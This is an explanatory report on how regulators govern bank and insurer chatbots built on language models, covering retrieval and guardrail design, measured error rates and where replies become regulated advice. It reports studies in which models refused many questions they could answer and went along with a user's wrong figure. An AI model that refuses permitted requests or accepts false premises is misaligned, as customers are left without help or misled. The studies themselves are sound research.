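# How financial supervisors govern generative AI chatbots that serve and advise customers

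## What financial chatbots do and who supervises them

A financial chatbot is a program that answers customers' typed or spoken questions on behalf of a bank, insurer, broker or adviser. Banks have used them for years, mainly to keep routine questions away from their call centres. Older chatbots pick a reply from a list written in advance by staff. Since about 2023, firms have begun to replace them with chatbots that use a large language model, which is software that has learned statistical patterns from a vast amount of text and generates new sentences in reply to a prompt. The newer chatbots can answer questions that staff did not anticipate, however the customer words them. They also sometimes produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the system's sources.

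Firms that offer these chatbots need a licence and are overseen by a supervisor, which is a public authority, or a body acting under one, that can examine and punish them. Supervisors in the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, South Korea and Singapore have so far dealt with chatbots mainly through duties that firms already had, and have added a growing number of documents about artificial intelligence (AI). Anyone can also ask general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about money, but no financial firm offers them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regards them as outside its remit, though a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

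### From question to answer

A customer asks an imaginary bank, "Can I repay my loan early without a charge?" The bank allows early repayment at any time. It charges nothing on loans signed since January 2024, but up to 1% of the amount repaid on older fixed-rate loans. The right answer therefore depends on when the loan was signed, which the customer has not mentioned.

A scripted bot looks for keywords such as "repay" and "early", or walks the customer through a menu, then displays a paragraph that the bank's staff wrote and approved. It often fails, usually by offering the wrong paragraph or asking the customer to rephrase. But it can display only approved text, so the bank can read every possible answer before launch.

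That is no longer possible with a language model, so the bank has to control the answer as the system produces it. Designs vary by firm, but a typical one works as follows.

1. The software receives the question and adds what it has about the conversation: earlier messages, the page the customer came from and, if the customer has logged in, perhaps the account itself. A guardrail, which is a filter or rule around the model, screens the question. It may catch abuse, attempts to manipulate the system, or topics that the bank wants staff to handle.
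2. Next comes retrieval, the search for relevant passages in the bank's own documents. The bank has already cut its terms, fee sheets and help pages into short passages and converted each into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. The software converts the question in the same way and fetches the closest matches. Here these might be the early-repayment clause, a help page about loans and, less usefully, a page about mortgages.
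3. The software then assembles a prompt from the bank's standing instructions ("answer only from the passages below"), the passages, the conversation and the question. The model produces a reply one word or part of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of all the text before it. The instructions and passages make a correct reply much more likely. Nothing in this step compares the finished sentence with the bank's terms.
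4. A second guardrail examines the draft. It may be a simple rule, such as a ban on naming particular investments, or another model that scores how well the passages support each claim. A draft that fails may go back for rewriting, or give way to a standard reply.
5. The customer receives the answer, or the system transfers the conversation to a member of staff, ideally with the transcript attached.

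The bank chooses how strict the second guardrail is. A strict setting sends many good answers to staff, which costs money and makes customers wait, while a loose one lets more errors through.

Korean banks are in the middle of this change. *은행 AI 상담, 전화·화면으로…'멀티모달 금융창구' 경쟁* (류, 2026), a report in the newspaper Electronic Times, describes how KB Kookmin Bank began in March 2026 to convert its customer chatbot from keywords and pre-set answers to generated ones. By September the bank was extending the approach to its telephone bot, using a language model, retrieval and speech recognition. The system shows the call as text on the customer's phone and opens the relevant screen in the app. Woori Bank will handle clear-cut tasks, such as looking up an account or issuing a document, through its existing procedures and leave complicated questions to the generative model. This division limits the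 risk of made-up answers to questions that a script handles badly. Both projects are still under way, so the report is evidence of where the banks are heading but not of how well the chatbots perform.

Some chatbots, called agents, take actions as well as answering questions. *챗봇 저물고 'AI 에이전트' 개막···은행권 AX 현주소는* (김, 2026) illustrates the trend with a scene in which a customer types a request to send 1,000 won to a friend. The app proposes a recipient from recent transfers, and the customer confirms and enters a PIN. The loan customer in the earlier example could likewise ask an agent to make the repayment, and an error about the charge would then lead to an incorrect payment.

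### How answers go wrong

The loan question is simple, and there are still at least five ways to get it wrong.

When people talk about hallucination, most mean an invented rule. Many British mortgage lenders let borrowers repay 10% of the balance each year without charge, and a model's training text probably includes many pages that mention this. If retrieval returns a weak match, the chatbot may tell the loan customer about a 10% allowance that the bank has never offered. A guardrail that checks whether the retrieved passages support the answer should stop this, since none of them mentions 10%. But the guardrail is often a model too, and it can make mistakes.

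An outdated document causes a different sort of error. If the bank's library still holds a 2022 fee sheet that lists an old 2% charge, the chatbot can retrieve the sheet and repeat it accurately, and the guardrail will let the answer through because the sheet supports it. To prevent such errors, someone must be responsible for each document and remove it when it expires.

A chatbot can also give an answer that is right in general but wrong for a particular customer. "You can repay at any time and there is no charge" is true of every loan signed since January 2024 but false for a customer who borrowed at a fixed rate in 2021. To avoid this mistake, the chatbot must ask when the loan began or read the loan record. But the more an answer draws on one person's circumstances, the closer it may come to the legal line between service and regulated advice, a recommendation that the law treats as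 financial advice.

A missing warning is harder to spot because every sentence in the answer can be true. The chatbot may correctly tell a customer with a newer loan that there is no charge, but leave out that insurance sold with the loan will end on the same day. Checking each statement against its source will not reveal the omission, so the tester needs a list of what a complete answer contains.

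Lastly, a chatbot can miss a complaint. A customer might write, "In March you told me it was free, and now you have taken £90." Under FCA rules, an expression of dissatisfaction like this can count as a complaint, which the firm must log and resolve, normally within eight weeks. A chatbot that treats the message as a question about charges may explain the charge correctly but fail to log the complaint.

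A single error rate for a chatbot does not show which of these failures caused the errors, and each needs a different fix. Complaint numbers are also a poor guide to how often chatbots fail. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms, currently receives very few complaints about firms' use of AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow, a law-firm blog on financial regulation. This may mean that serious errors are rare, but it is equally consistent with customers seldom discovering that an answer was wrong, or with complaints made to the chatbot going no further.

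### How common the chatbots are

*Regulating AI in the financial sector* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation that serves central banks, names customer support chatbots among the three AI uses in finance that most deserve attention. The other two are fraud detection and the assessment of credit and insurance risks.

The most recent UK figures on AI use are in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth in a series of surveys, which the Bank ran jointly with the FCA and published on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. Of all respondents, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, although the Bank and the FCA caution that the respondents and the scope have changed between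 rounds. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, now accounts for 56% of the systems that firms reported. The nearest earlier figure is in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), where foundation models, the large general models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of uses. The two categories do not match exactly, but generative AI's share has clearly grown.

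The closest figure for chatbots is the 16% of full respondents, or about 17 firms, that used AI agents for automated customer communications. Including planned deployments, the share is 34%. This figure may omit chatbots that only answer questions, if they were not counted as agents, and may include agents that only write outgoing emails. Firms also apply the word "agent" loosely, since 80% used agents to support decisions but only 2% had any with broad autonomy. Including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to let agents carry out sensitive tasks such as starting payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers.

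The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's worldwide survey, the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), found that 74% of responding firms had AI-powered customer support at pilot stage or beyond, with 82% among financial technology companies and 67% among established institutions. The 74% includes small trials as well as public launches, and "customer support" can include tools that only staff see. The British figure of 16% does not contradict this because it covers a different group of firms and measures something different.

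Surveys by supervisors probably also overstate how far AI has spread among small firms. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a separate official survey from early 2025 in which 21% of financial and real estate firms had adopted AI, compared with 75% in the regulators' 2024 survey. Across the economy, larger firms were more than twice as likely as smaller ones to have adopted AI. In the 2026 survey, almost half the firms reported ten or fewer AI systems, while ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems reported (Wraight 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). A customer of a big bank is therefore much more likely to encounter one of these chatbots than a customer of a local broker.

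Firms often buy the AI they use. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the systems in the 2026 survey and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, up from 35% in 2024. About 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI they had bought, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. This matters for supervision because the authority that supervises a bank often has no power over the model provider, the company that built the language model.

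### The supervisors

In the UK, two authorities would take an interest in the imaginary bank's chatbot. The FCA supervises conduct, including how firms treat their customers, so it would be concerned if the chatbot misled a customer about a charge. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. It would be concerned if the bank lost control of its models. The Bank of England also monitors the financial system as a whole.

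The three also share the newer task of overseeing critical third parties, companies whose failure could disrupt the whole financial system. The Treasury has designated four cloud suppliers, the European or British arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. According to Wraight, oversight was due to begin on 13 July 2026. It covers resilience, not whether a model answers a loan question correctly. Specialist model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list.

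The EU divides supervision between EU and national authorities. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) draft technical standards and issue guidance for their sectors. National authorities, such as BaFin in Germany, supervise most firms day to day, while the European Central Bank directly supervises the soundness of the largest euro-area banks. For the loan question, the relevant supervisor is usually national.

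American supervision depends on the type of firm and who licensed it. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share supervision of banks. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces federal consumer law at the larger banks and many nonbank lenders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees brokers and investment advisers, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body overseen by the SEC, examines brokers. The states license many lenders and are the main supervisors of insurance. A company that sells loans, shares and insurance through one chatbot could answer to half a dozen of these bodies.

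In South Korea, the Financial Services Commission (FSC) makes policy and grants licences, while the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS) inspects firms under the FSC's direction and handles customer disputes. In Singapore, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is both the central bank and the supervisor of banks, insurers, brokers and advisers.

### Law, rules, guidance and examples

These authorities publish a great deal about AI, and the documents differ in what happens to a firm that ignores them.

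Legislatures pass laws, which bind everyone they cover. In the EU, a regulation applies directly, while a directive takes effect through laws that each member state passes. Supervisors make rules under powers the law gives them, and these rules are just as binding on firms. The FCA's Handbook marks rules with an R and guidance with a G. Breaking a rule can lead to a fine or the loss of a licence.

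Guidance sets out what a supervisor expects. A firm does not break the law merely by departing from it, but doing so can affect how the firm is supervised. In Singapore, MAS can consider how well a firm follows its guidelines when assessing the firm's risk, and firms it considers risky can expect closer attention. In the United States, the banking agencies wrote into their regulations in 2021 that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law, although examiners continue to use it.

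Good-practice examples, which describe what some firms have done well or badly, are weaker still. On 19 October 2026 the FCA published a collection of them, *AI in financial services* (2026), drawn from its supervision and from schemes in which it helps firms try out AI. The examples cover topics such as comparing results across groups of customers and assigning responsibility, and they introduce no new requirements, as EconoTimes reports. A firm that falls well short of them has not broken a rule by doing so, but it will probably find it harder to persuade the FCA that it met its binding duties, all of which predate the examples. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard sums up the FCA's position as no new AI rules, with existing ones continuing to apply.

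Singapore has used both softer forms in quick succession. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) released a toolkit for managing AI risk on 20 March 2026, developed with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other companies, and the country's banking association issued a handbook on guardrails four days later. The handbook's two case studies cover extracting and summarising documents and generating code, so a bank with a customer chatbot must adapt the lessons itself. The MAS guidelines followed on 7 October and cover every financial institution and every form of AI. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, lists two start dates for them, a year apart.

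The table gives the main instruments that bear on a firm's chatbot.

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Date | Legal force | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | MiFID II, the directive on investment services | 2014 | Law, through national statutes | 3 January 2018 |
| EU | Directive on financial contracts concluded at a distance | November 2023 | Law, through national statutes | 19 June 2026 |
| EU | AI Act | June 2024 | Law, directly applicable | In stages from 2 February 2025 |
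| EU | ESMA statement on AI in retail investment services | May 2024 | Guidance | On publication |
| EU | EIOPA opinion on AI governance in insurance | August 2025 | Guidance, addressed to national authorities | On publication |
| UK | Senior Managers and Certification Regime | 2013 onwards | Law and rules | March 2016 for banks, later for other firms |
| UK | FCA Consumer Duty | July 2022 | Rule | 31 July 2023 |
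| UK | PRA model risk management principles for banks | May 2023 | Guidance | 17 May 2024 |
| UK | Critical third parties rules | November 2024 | Rule | 1 January 2025, for each supplier once designated |
| UK | FCA good and poor practice on AI | 19 October 2026 | Good-practice examples | None |
| US | Ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive acts, Dodd-Frank Act | July 2010 | Law | July 2011 |
| US | Federal Reserve and OCC guidance on model risk | First issued April 2011 | Guidance | On issue |
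| US | SEC Regulation Best Interest | June 2019 | Rule | 30 June 2020 |
| US | State insurance commissioners' model bulletin on AI | December 2023 | Guidance, where a state adopts it | Varies by state |
| US | FINRA Regulatory Notice 24-09 on generative AI | June 2024 | Guidance | On publication |
| South Korea | Financial Consumer Protection Act | March 2020 | Law | 25 March 2021 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | January 2025 | Law | 22 January 2026 |
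| South Korea | FSC guideline on AI in finance | By June 2026 | Guidance | In effect by June 2026 |
| Singapore | Financial Advisers Act | 2001 | Law | October 2002 |
| Singapore | MAS toolkit on AI risk management | 20 March 2026 | Good-practice examples | None |
| Singapore | Banking association's handbook on guardrails | 24 March 2026 | Good-practice examples, from industry | None |
| Singapore | MAS guidelines on AI risk management | 7 October 2026 | Guidance | 7 October 2027 for oversight and risk systems, 7 October 2028 for controls over each system's life cycle |

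Only two of the laws in the table, the EU's AI Act and Korea's AI Basic Act, are about AI, and neither is specific to finance. Nearly everything financial supervisors have issued on AI is guidance or a set of examples. The binding duties mostly come from older, technology-neutral rules, which would already apply if the imaginary bank's chatbot misstated a charge.

Some of these entries will change soon. MAS intends to consult firms in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). In the UK, the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) put seven recommendations to the authority's board on 6 July. The first is to secure and adapt the perimeter, the legal line between activities that need a financial licence and those that do not. In *Report issued by the Mills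 Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman expects the FCA to review that line within three to six months and expects the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime to stay as they are.

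## How often chatbots give wrong financial answers

Published error rates for AI chatbots on financial questions range from under 1.5% to 57%. The lowest is a Malaysian bank's own count of hallucinations in its chatbot. The 57% rate comes from a software company that tested ChatGPT, Claude and similar products on money questions and failed any answer that left out a required point. Most published tests also cover general-purpose chatbots, which usually answer from their training data or a web search. A bank's chatbot answers from the bank's own documents, so it is likely to make different kinds of errors, and at a different rate.

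### General-purpose chatbots

Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advice firms, ran one of the largest tests. For its report *Artificial Authority*, published in September 2026, it put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each, on subjects such as debt, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. The 17 models still in service failed 57% of the time, according to Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026). On hard questions, which combined several tax rules with exact figures, they failed 88% of the time. Some models failed 99% of the hard questions, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026). The models passed only 54% of the time on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation.

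Saturn passed an answer only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline on the marking list, so the 57% failure rate does not mean that most answers contained a false statement. Of the failures, 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and another 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures and out-of-date rules for 2.3%. About 3.5% of all answers therefore failed because of an invented rule, and about a quarter of all answers failed for any reason other than incompleteness. An omission can still lose a customer a lot of money, for example if an answer about withdrawing a pension leaves out the tax. Saturn also has a commercial interest in the result, because its customers are advisers who compete with free chatbots.

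In 2026 the consumer group Which? put 15 common money questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity and to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. It marked each answer out of 20 on accuracy and on four other criteria. Average accuracy marks ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. Partly correct answers earned some of the marks, so a mark of 67% does not mean that a third of the answers were wrong.

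ChatGPT named a savings product that does not exist and sent the researchers to a pensions advice service that has closed. Copilot and AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. When the researchers asked about travel insurance without mentioning the UK, three of the five chatbots gave information unsuitable for a British customer. The chatbots did best on topics where good explanations are easy to find online, such as paying off debt or the value of the state pension. Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI said it got different results in its own runs with web search on.

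Google's objection is a good reason to ignore the rankings. In an earlier test in September 2025, Which? put 40 questions to six tools, with money as one of four subjects. Perplexity came top with 71% overall, but in 2026 it tied for last with 60%. In the 2025 test, the researchers also deliberately included a wrong figure, asking how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance" when the limit on these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both gave advice without correcting it. Customers who start with a wrong fact are therefore at particular risk.

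Language models also do poorly on tax questions in academic work. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains*, a 2025 paper on training models for personal finance, covers answers to 504 questions from an online forum and reports most errors in tax and insurance and the fewest in budgeting and debt. The models were mostly small and other language models scored the answers, so the pattern of errors across topics is more useful than the scores.

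Some advice is neither right nor wrong, so researchers have measured its consistency instead. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked seven models how to divide the savings of 800 real households between investments, changing only each household's answer to a question about its attitude to risk. People often answer such questions differently when asked again, so a careful adviser would not rely heavily on a single answer. Most of the models responded to the answer as strongly as when the researchers told them it was very reliable. Adjusting for the answer's measured unreliability would have cut the swings in advice by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3.

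Warning the models that the answer was unreliable created another problem, because they then moved cautious clients towards a standard, moderate portfolio. They advised people unwilling to take any risk to hold 22% in stocks instead of 4%. University of Georgia researchers also found that chatbots gave inconsistent financial advice (Peat, 2026, *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*).

### How often models guess

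The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" that is easy to mistake for an error rate. Its test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), measures how well models recall facts in business, law, health and other fields. The firm calculates the rate as follows:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

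The rate excludes correct answers and measures the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or an admission that it did not know.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on its highest setting, gave the most correct answers, at 79% of the questions. Its net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong. The remaining 9% were partial or not attempted. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the 21% it did not answer correctly, was therefore about 57%, although it got only about 12% of all the questions wrong.

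Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4% on some settings. A model with a 4% rate gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all the questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. A small model can have a rate this low without knowing much if it declines most of the questions it cannot answer. A bank that can pass unanswered questions to its staff may reasonably prefer a model that declines often to one that knows more but guesses.

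These results have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models gave only slightly more correct answers than wrong ones. A year later the best net score is 67, although the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy. Findings about models from 2024 or 2025 may therefore understate how well current models perform. The test also uses deliberately difficult questions, so its 12% does not estimate how often a model would be wrong about a bank's charges.

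### Firms' own chatbots

The most detailed figures on a financial firm's chatbot come from *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a South Korean paper whose team includes researchers from KakaoBank. It reports an internal field test of a financial service that retrieves documents to answer questions. Human assessors read 2,265 answers and flagged 960 (42%) as errors, including answers that merely needed trimming, answers drawn from outdated documents and poor responses to people trying to manipulate the chatbot. Experts then examined 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. If the same proportion holds for the other flagged answers, about 21.9% of all the answers were hallucinations.

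About two-thirds of the 224 responses counted as hallucinations made claims that the retrieved documents did not support. In 65 of them, the documents did not contain the answer, so the chatbot should have declined to give one. Another 22 contained a wrong number. The count also includes 11 cases in which the chatbot refused to answer although it had the information, which most people would not call hallucination. Some of the questions were attempts to manipulate the chatbot, so the mix probably differs from what ordinary customers ask. Even so, a rate near one in five is far too high for questions about money.

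The reported rate is much lower at Ryt Bank, a Malaysian digital bank whose customers can make payments by typing a request. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports hallucinations in fewer than 1.5% of live cases there, mostly in answers to frequently asked questions. The bank tolerates a rate of up to 2% for those answers and 0.5% for payments, where the customer must also approve a summary before any money moves. Several of the paper's authors work for the bank or its AI developer.

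Differences in quality between the two systems may explain part of the gap between 1.5% and 21.9%. But the Korean assessors looked only at answers generated from documents and used a wide definition of hallucination, while the Malaysian count covers a service that also handles payments. Without a common definition, customers and supervisors cannot use the two numbers to decide which chatbot is safer.

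*FinRAG-12B* describes a model that Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) built for banks and that more than 40 financial institutions use. On 3,297 real questions from customers of a large US credit union, the model resolved 84.5% without passing the customer to staff, compared with 77.4% for an older model. These rates do not measure accuracy, because a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask for a person, so the answer can count as resolved. Only about two-thirds of customers were satisfied even when the chatbot had resolved their question.

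These figures all come from the companies that build or run the chatbots, or from researchers working with them, not from supervisors. The Bank of England's survey with the FCA counted the firms that use AI agents to communicate with customers, but that count does not show how often the agents are wrong. A supervisor can more easily obtain comparable error rates than a researcher can, because it can require firms to count errors in the same way.

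### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Retrieval helps most when the model lacks a fact that the firm's documents contain. Cho and colleagues gave two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 404 questions from simulated customer conversations, together with passages from Korean official documents. Content errors, such as contradicting the passages, adding unsupported claims or answering a different question, appeared in 3.5% of GPT-4o's answers and 5.2% of Gemini's.

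Both models were much worse at judging whether they could answer. GPT-4o refused 186 of the 404 questions, or 46%, although the passages contained the answer. Gemini rarely refused without reason, but it answered 44 times when the passages did not contain the answer. A firm that looked only at content errors would have rated the two models as similar, although customers would have had very different experiences with them.

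Training can shift this balance. Katerenchuk and colleagues tested three models on 258 banking questions, some of which could not be answered from the supplied passages. Their starting model replied "I don't know" to 4.3% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 did so for 20.2%. After they trained the starting model on data in which 22% of the examples had no answer in the passages, its rate rose to 12%. In a closely related version, 44% of the refusals were to questions that the chatbot could have answered, and each would have sent a customer to a person or left the customer without help.

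Retrieval can also supply the wrong passages. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compares AI agents given the correct documents with agents that relied on an imperfect search. Every agent succeeded much less often with the search, and neither a more capable model nor detailed written instructions made up for incorrect evidence.

Even with the correct documents, a chatbot can fail when a request involves several rules. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in a simulated bank with 698 documents and 97 customer requests, such as replacing a card or disputing a transaction. On average, a request required information from about 19 documents and nearly ten actions in the bank's systems. In one example, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a card, but the bank's policies and the card's history require the chatbot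 to cancel it instead. A chatbot succeeded only if the bank's records were correct at the end.

The best agent, using GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the requests. No agent completed more than 13.4% of them on every one of four attempts. Even with exactly the right documents, the best result was only 39.7%, by Claude Opus 4.5, so the agents had trouble applying the rules as well as finding the documents. *Learning on the Job* (July 2026) lists the same figures, about 25% and 40%, as the best published results, but both models date from 2025 and stronger ones are now available. The tasks are also much harder than answering a question about a repayment charge, and the results are a better guide to the risks of agents that change accounts than to those of chatbots that only answer questions.

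A firm can add a second model to check each answer against the passages, which is one form of the guardrail described earlier. Cho and colleagues tested this on 808 conversations, half of which contained an error they had inserted. The best off-the-shelf model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 84% of the errors, and 88% of its warnings were correct. Errors are rarer in live use, so a larger share of the warnings would be false. If 50 of every 1,000 answers were wrong, a checker with the same rates of detection and false alarm would catch about 42 of them, miss 8 and also stop about 105 good answers. A much smaller model trained for the task outperformed all the larger ones on a broader version of the test.

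### Comparison with people, and with no advice

A chatbot's error rate is easier to judge when compared with that of the person who would otherwise have answered. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes such a comparison, in which 190 professional advisers and nine language models chose one of seven portfolios for each of the same ten fictional wealthy clients.

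The advisers tended to project their own investment preferences onto clients, especially when they recommended riskier portfolios. Most versions of the models chose more cautious portfolios and responded less to differences between clients, and the added caution did little to reduce long-term ups and downs. After 20 years, £100,000 invested on the most cautious model's advice would have grown to an estimated £189,100, compared with £230,700 on the average adviser's. But a typical annual fee of 1% would have reduced the adviser's figure to about £190,300. The study had no error rate because it did not define a single correct portfolio for each client.

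Banks mostly use chatbots in place of call-centre staff, not investment advisers. Published error rates for call-centre staff are hard to find, which makes it difficult to judge whether a chatbot's error rate is acceptable. A chatbot that misstates a charge 3% of the time would be better than staff who do so 5% of the time but worse than staff who do so 1% of the time. Firms that record and review their calls could measure chatbot and staff errors in the same way.

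Many people would get no financial advice without a chatbot. In a study described by MIT Sloan (2026), researchers asked 1,000 adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing, and put these to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. They then simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice from age 22 to 89. *AI Financial Advice* (2026), which also combines a survey with simulation, concludes that the advice broadly agrees with economists' theory of how households should save and invest over a lifetime. It presents the models as a potentially cheap and widely available alternative to human advisers, who can be expensive and have conflicts of interest. MIT Sloan reports that the advice was weaker on sudden changes such as unemployment, and often let investments drift from their intended mix.

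The benefit also depended on the person asking. Requests written by people with more financial knowledge or more experience of AI led to greater simulated wealth. Saturn's results also suggest that accuracy varies between users, since free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. People who cannot afford an adviser are the most likely to rely on a free chatbot, so those with the most to gain from automated advice may receive the least accurate answers.

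## When a chatbot's answer counts as regulated advice

A customer of the imaginary bank is 41 and keeps £15,000 in a savings account that pays 1% a year. The customer asks the bank's chatbot what to do with the money. It could respond in any of five ways:

1. A fact about a product: "The Growth Fund charges 0.2% a year, and its value can fall."
2. General guidance: "Many people keep three to six months' spending in cash and consider investing money they will not need for at least five years."
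3. A suggestion for "people like you": "Customers with more than £10,000 in cash and no expensive debts could consider the Growth Fund."
4. A personal recommendation: "You have a steady salary and will not need this money for ten years, so put £9,000 into the Growth Fund."
5. An action: the chatbot buys £9,000 of the fund for the customer.

None of the five jurisdictions treats the first two replies as regulated advice, although both must still be accurate. The third reply is harder to classify because the bank has named a product without looking closely at the customer. All five jurisdictions regulate the fourth reply as advice. The fifth reply falls under the rules on trading and managing money, and also under the advice rules if the chatbot chose the fund.

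| | EU | UK | US | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "People like you" | Probably advice | Targeted support, with its own permission | Probably a recommendation | Probably a recommendation | Probably advice |
| Main duty after a personal recommendation | Suitability | Suitability | Best interest for brokers, fiduciary duty for advisers | Suitability and a duty to explain | A reasonable basis for the recommendation |
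| Order that the customer chose | Check of knowledge and experience for complex products | As in the EU | No suitability check for most products | Check that riskier products are appropriate | Check of knowledge and experience for complex products |
| Trades that the chatbot chooses under a standing mandate | Portfolio management, with suitability | As in the EU | Discretionary advice, with fiduciary duty | Discretionary investment licence | Fund management licence |

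### Where each legal system draws the line

In the EU, MiFID II defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about one or more transactions in financial instruments, such as shares and funds. The recommendation must concern a particular instrument, so "consider investing" is not advice. It is personal if the firm either presents it as suitable for the customer or bases it on the customer's circumstances. The third reply may therefore count as advice even if the chatbot has checked nothing, because "people like you" hints that the fund suits the customer. Recommendations issued only to the public do not count, but this exception is unlikely to cover a private chat with one customer.

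A firm that gives advice must meet the suitability duty, which means recommending only what fits the customer's circumstances, aims and tolerance for loss. It must ask about all of these and explain in writing, normally before the purchase, why the product fits. Under the detailed rules, automating the advice does not reduce the firm's responsibility. If the customer places an order without advice, the firm must check the customer's knowledge and experience for complex products, but need not check anything for simple products bought on the customer's own initiative. Under the directive's preamble, however, a purchase is not on the customer's own initiative if it responds to a personalised message meant to influence the choice of a specific product. A bank may therefore lose this exemption if its chatbot nudges a customer towards a fund, even if the nudge falls short of advice.

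ESMA's statement of May 2024 did not change what counts as regulated advice. ESMA listed customer-service chatbots and support for advisers among the likely uses of AI, warned of inaccurate output, and told firms that their duty to act in the customer's best interest applies whatever tool they use. The statement also covers employees who consult a public chatbot such as ChatGPT without their managers' approval. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed a package of retail investment reforms that adjusts the suitability test but still defines regulated advice by whether the customer receives a personal recommendation.

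In the UK, what counts as regulated investment advice depends on whether the business is licensed. An unlicensed business generally needs permission to advise investors on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, even if the advice ignores their circumstances. For most licensed firms, only a personal recommendation has counted as regulated advice since January 2018. A bank can therefore say more about a fund in general terms than an unlicensed company can.

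Since April 2026, licensed firms have also been able to offer targeted support, which falls between guidance and advice. A firm with the right permission defines a group of customers by shared characteristics, such as holding a lot of cash and no expensive debt, and prepares a suggestion for that group. It must have reasonable grounds to believe the suggestion will leave people in the group better off, and must tell them it is not individual advice. Targeted support covers pensions and investments, and the third reply could fit it well if the chatbot delivered the suggestion as prepared. If the language model adjusted it to the customer's salary or plans, the bank would be giving full advice without having assessed suitability. The FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, applies to all five replies.

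In American law, the rules on investment advice depend on who gives it. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. Advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, meaning they must put the client's interests first. The Act excludes banks, and brokers whose advice is only incidental to their trading service. Those brokers fall under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, which applies when they recommend a securities transaction or strategy to a retail customer. The imaginary bank would probably sell the Growth Fund through a brokerage affiliate, so Regulation Best Interest is the rule most likely to apply.

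The SEC and FINRA have no precise definition of a recommendation, so they ask whether a reasonable person would see the message as a call to act. In 2001 guidance on online brokers, FINRA's predecessor said that a message is more likely to be a recommendation the more closely it is tailored to a customer or a targeted group. A chatbot reply aimed at a targeted group could therefore come close to being a recommendation. A broker that makes a recommendation must have a reasonable basis to believe that it is in the customer's best interest, disclose important facts, and deal with its own conflicts of interest.

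In July 2023 the SEC proposed a broader rule that would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in any technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour, if the technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors' interests. Because the proposal covered interactions with investors as well as recommendations, a chatbot that steered customers towards products profitable for the firm could have broken the rule without giving advice. Firms objected that the definition of technology was broad enough to cover ordinary software. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, and said that any future action would begin with a new proposal. The older duties still apply, mostly when a firm makes a recommendation.

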